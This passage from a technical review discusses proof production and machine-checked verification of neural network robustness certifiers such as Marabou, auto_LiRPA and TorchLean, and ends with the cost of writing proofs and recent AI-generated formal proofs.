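The proofs contained more than 1.46 million final cases, or about 13,000 per property. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, affecting 16 of the 113 properties. cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, confirmed all 77 in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's answers were therefore right, but some of its multipliers were wrong, probably because of rounding.

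The 5.7% figure is somewhat optimistic, because Isac and colleagues turned off parts of Marabou that could not yet record proofs. They left preprocessing on, which simplifies the problem before the search begins, but the proofs don't cover it. An error in preprocessing could make Marabou prove the wrong property.

Their method handles only functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. All 29 of Marabou's false certificates on SoundnessBench came from networks with tanh units or from vision transformers. Both use curved functions, so the method could not have produced proofs for them.

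Proofs can also become too large to store. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. Isac and colleagues explain that a method that always produced short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, settling a major open problem in computer science.

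The checker can have errors too. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that checks the same proof trees. The replacement is written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them, and it uses proved theorems to check the contradictions.

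An evaluator can't simply add proof production to another verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that this kind of proof depends on a particular verifier and can't test most others, whereas planted counterexamples can test any verifier.

### Proving the rules of bound propagation

A compromise is to prove each rule for computing bounds correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof for a matrix layer in interval bound propagation is short. Wx − Wμ = W(x − μ), so if each entry of the input x lies within r of the centre μ, no entry of Wx − Wμ can exceed the matching entry of |W|r in size. A proof for the whole network combines the proofs for its layers.

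Such a proof would have exposed auto_LiRPA's faulty bound on x². On an interval [l, u], the chord lies at or above the curve because

(l + u)x − lu − x² = (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0.

The library used the tangent at the midpoint m instead, and

(2mx − m²) − x² = −(x − m)² ≤ 0.

The tangent is therefore a lower bound, and no correct proof assistant would accept it as an upper bound.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for proving certifying code correct in Lean, a proof assistant. It includes interval bounds with a soundness proof, CROWN-style linear bounds, and a checker for certificates from outside programs. The framework's own bound propagation runs only on demonstration-sized problems, so certificates for larger networks must come from outside programs.

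TorchLean also addresses a problem that proving the rules correct does not solve. Researchers usually train a network in one program and export it to another format for verification, and the two versions may treat padding, data layout or preprocessing differently. A certificate can then be correct for the exported version but not for the network people use. George and colleagues define the network once in Lean and use that definition to run it, compute bounds and check certificates. Their GPU code remains outside the proof, so users have to trust that it matches the definition.

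### Errors that still need tests

The table compares the two routes on errors from earlier sections. It assumes that the axioms and the proof checker are correct.

| Error | Dafny certifier | Marabou with checked proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bound in the code | The proof rules it out | The checker rejects it, except in preprocessing |
| Rounding in the certifier | Exact fractions rule it out | The checker exposes it if the checker's own arithmetic is exact |
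| Rounding in the network | Not covered | Not covered |
| Budget in the wrong units | Not covered | Not covered |
| Different weights in use | Not covered | Not covered |

Proof can largely replace attacks for finding errors in the certifier's calculations. Attacks on the deployed system are still needed for the last two rows, because those attacks start from raw images and use the weights that users will run. Neither proof covers randomised smoothing, which would also need tests of its random numbers and sampling.

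### The cost of writing proofs

Formal verification has historically required a lot of expert labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives two well-known examples. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. The seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, which helps explain why they chose such a simple certifier.

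AI systems have recently taken over much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because a machine may write a much longer proof than a person would.

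*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB and a model of one computing environment. They concern crashes and memory errors in ordinary software, not the soundness of robustness certifiers, but they suggest that the work of writing proofs is becoming a weaker reason to leave a certifier unverified. Adding biases and convolutions to the Dafny program, for example, would mostly require more code and more proofs of the same general kind. Making proofs easier to write wouldn't by itself shorten the 19 hours of computation for CIFAR-10 or shrink Marabou's proof trees.

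People also have to check what the machine has proved. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions that users have to trust. For a robustness certifier, the trusted part would include the definition of robustness, the model of each layer, and the norm and units of ε. If any of these is wrong, the proof could be valid but establish the wrong guarantee.
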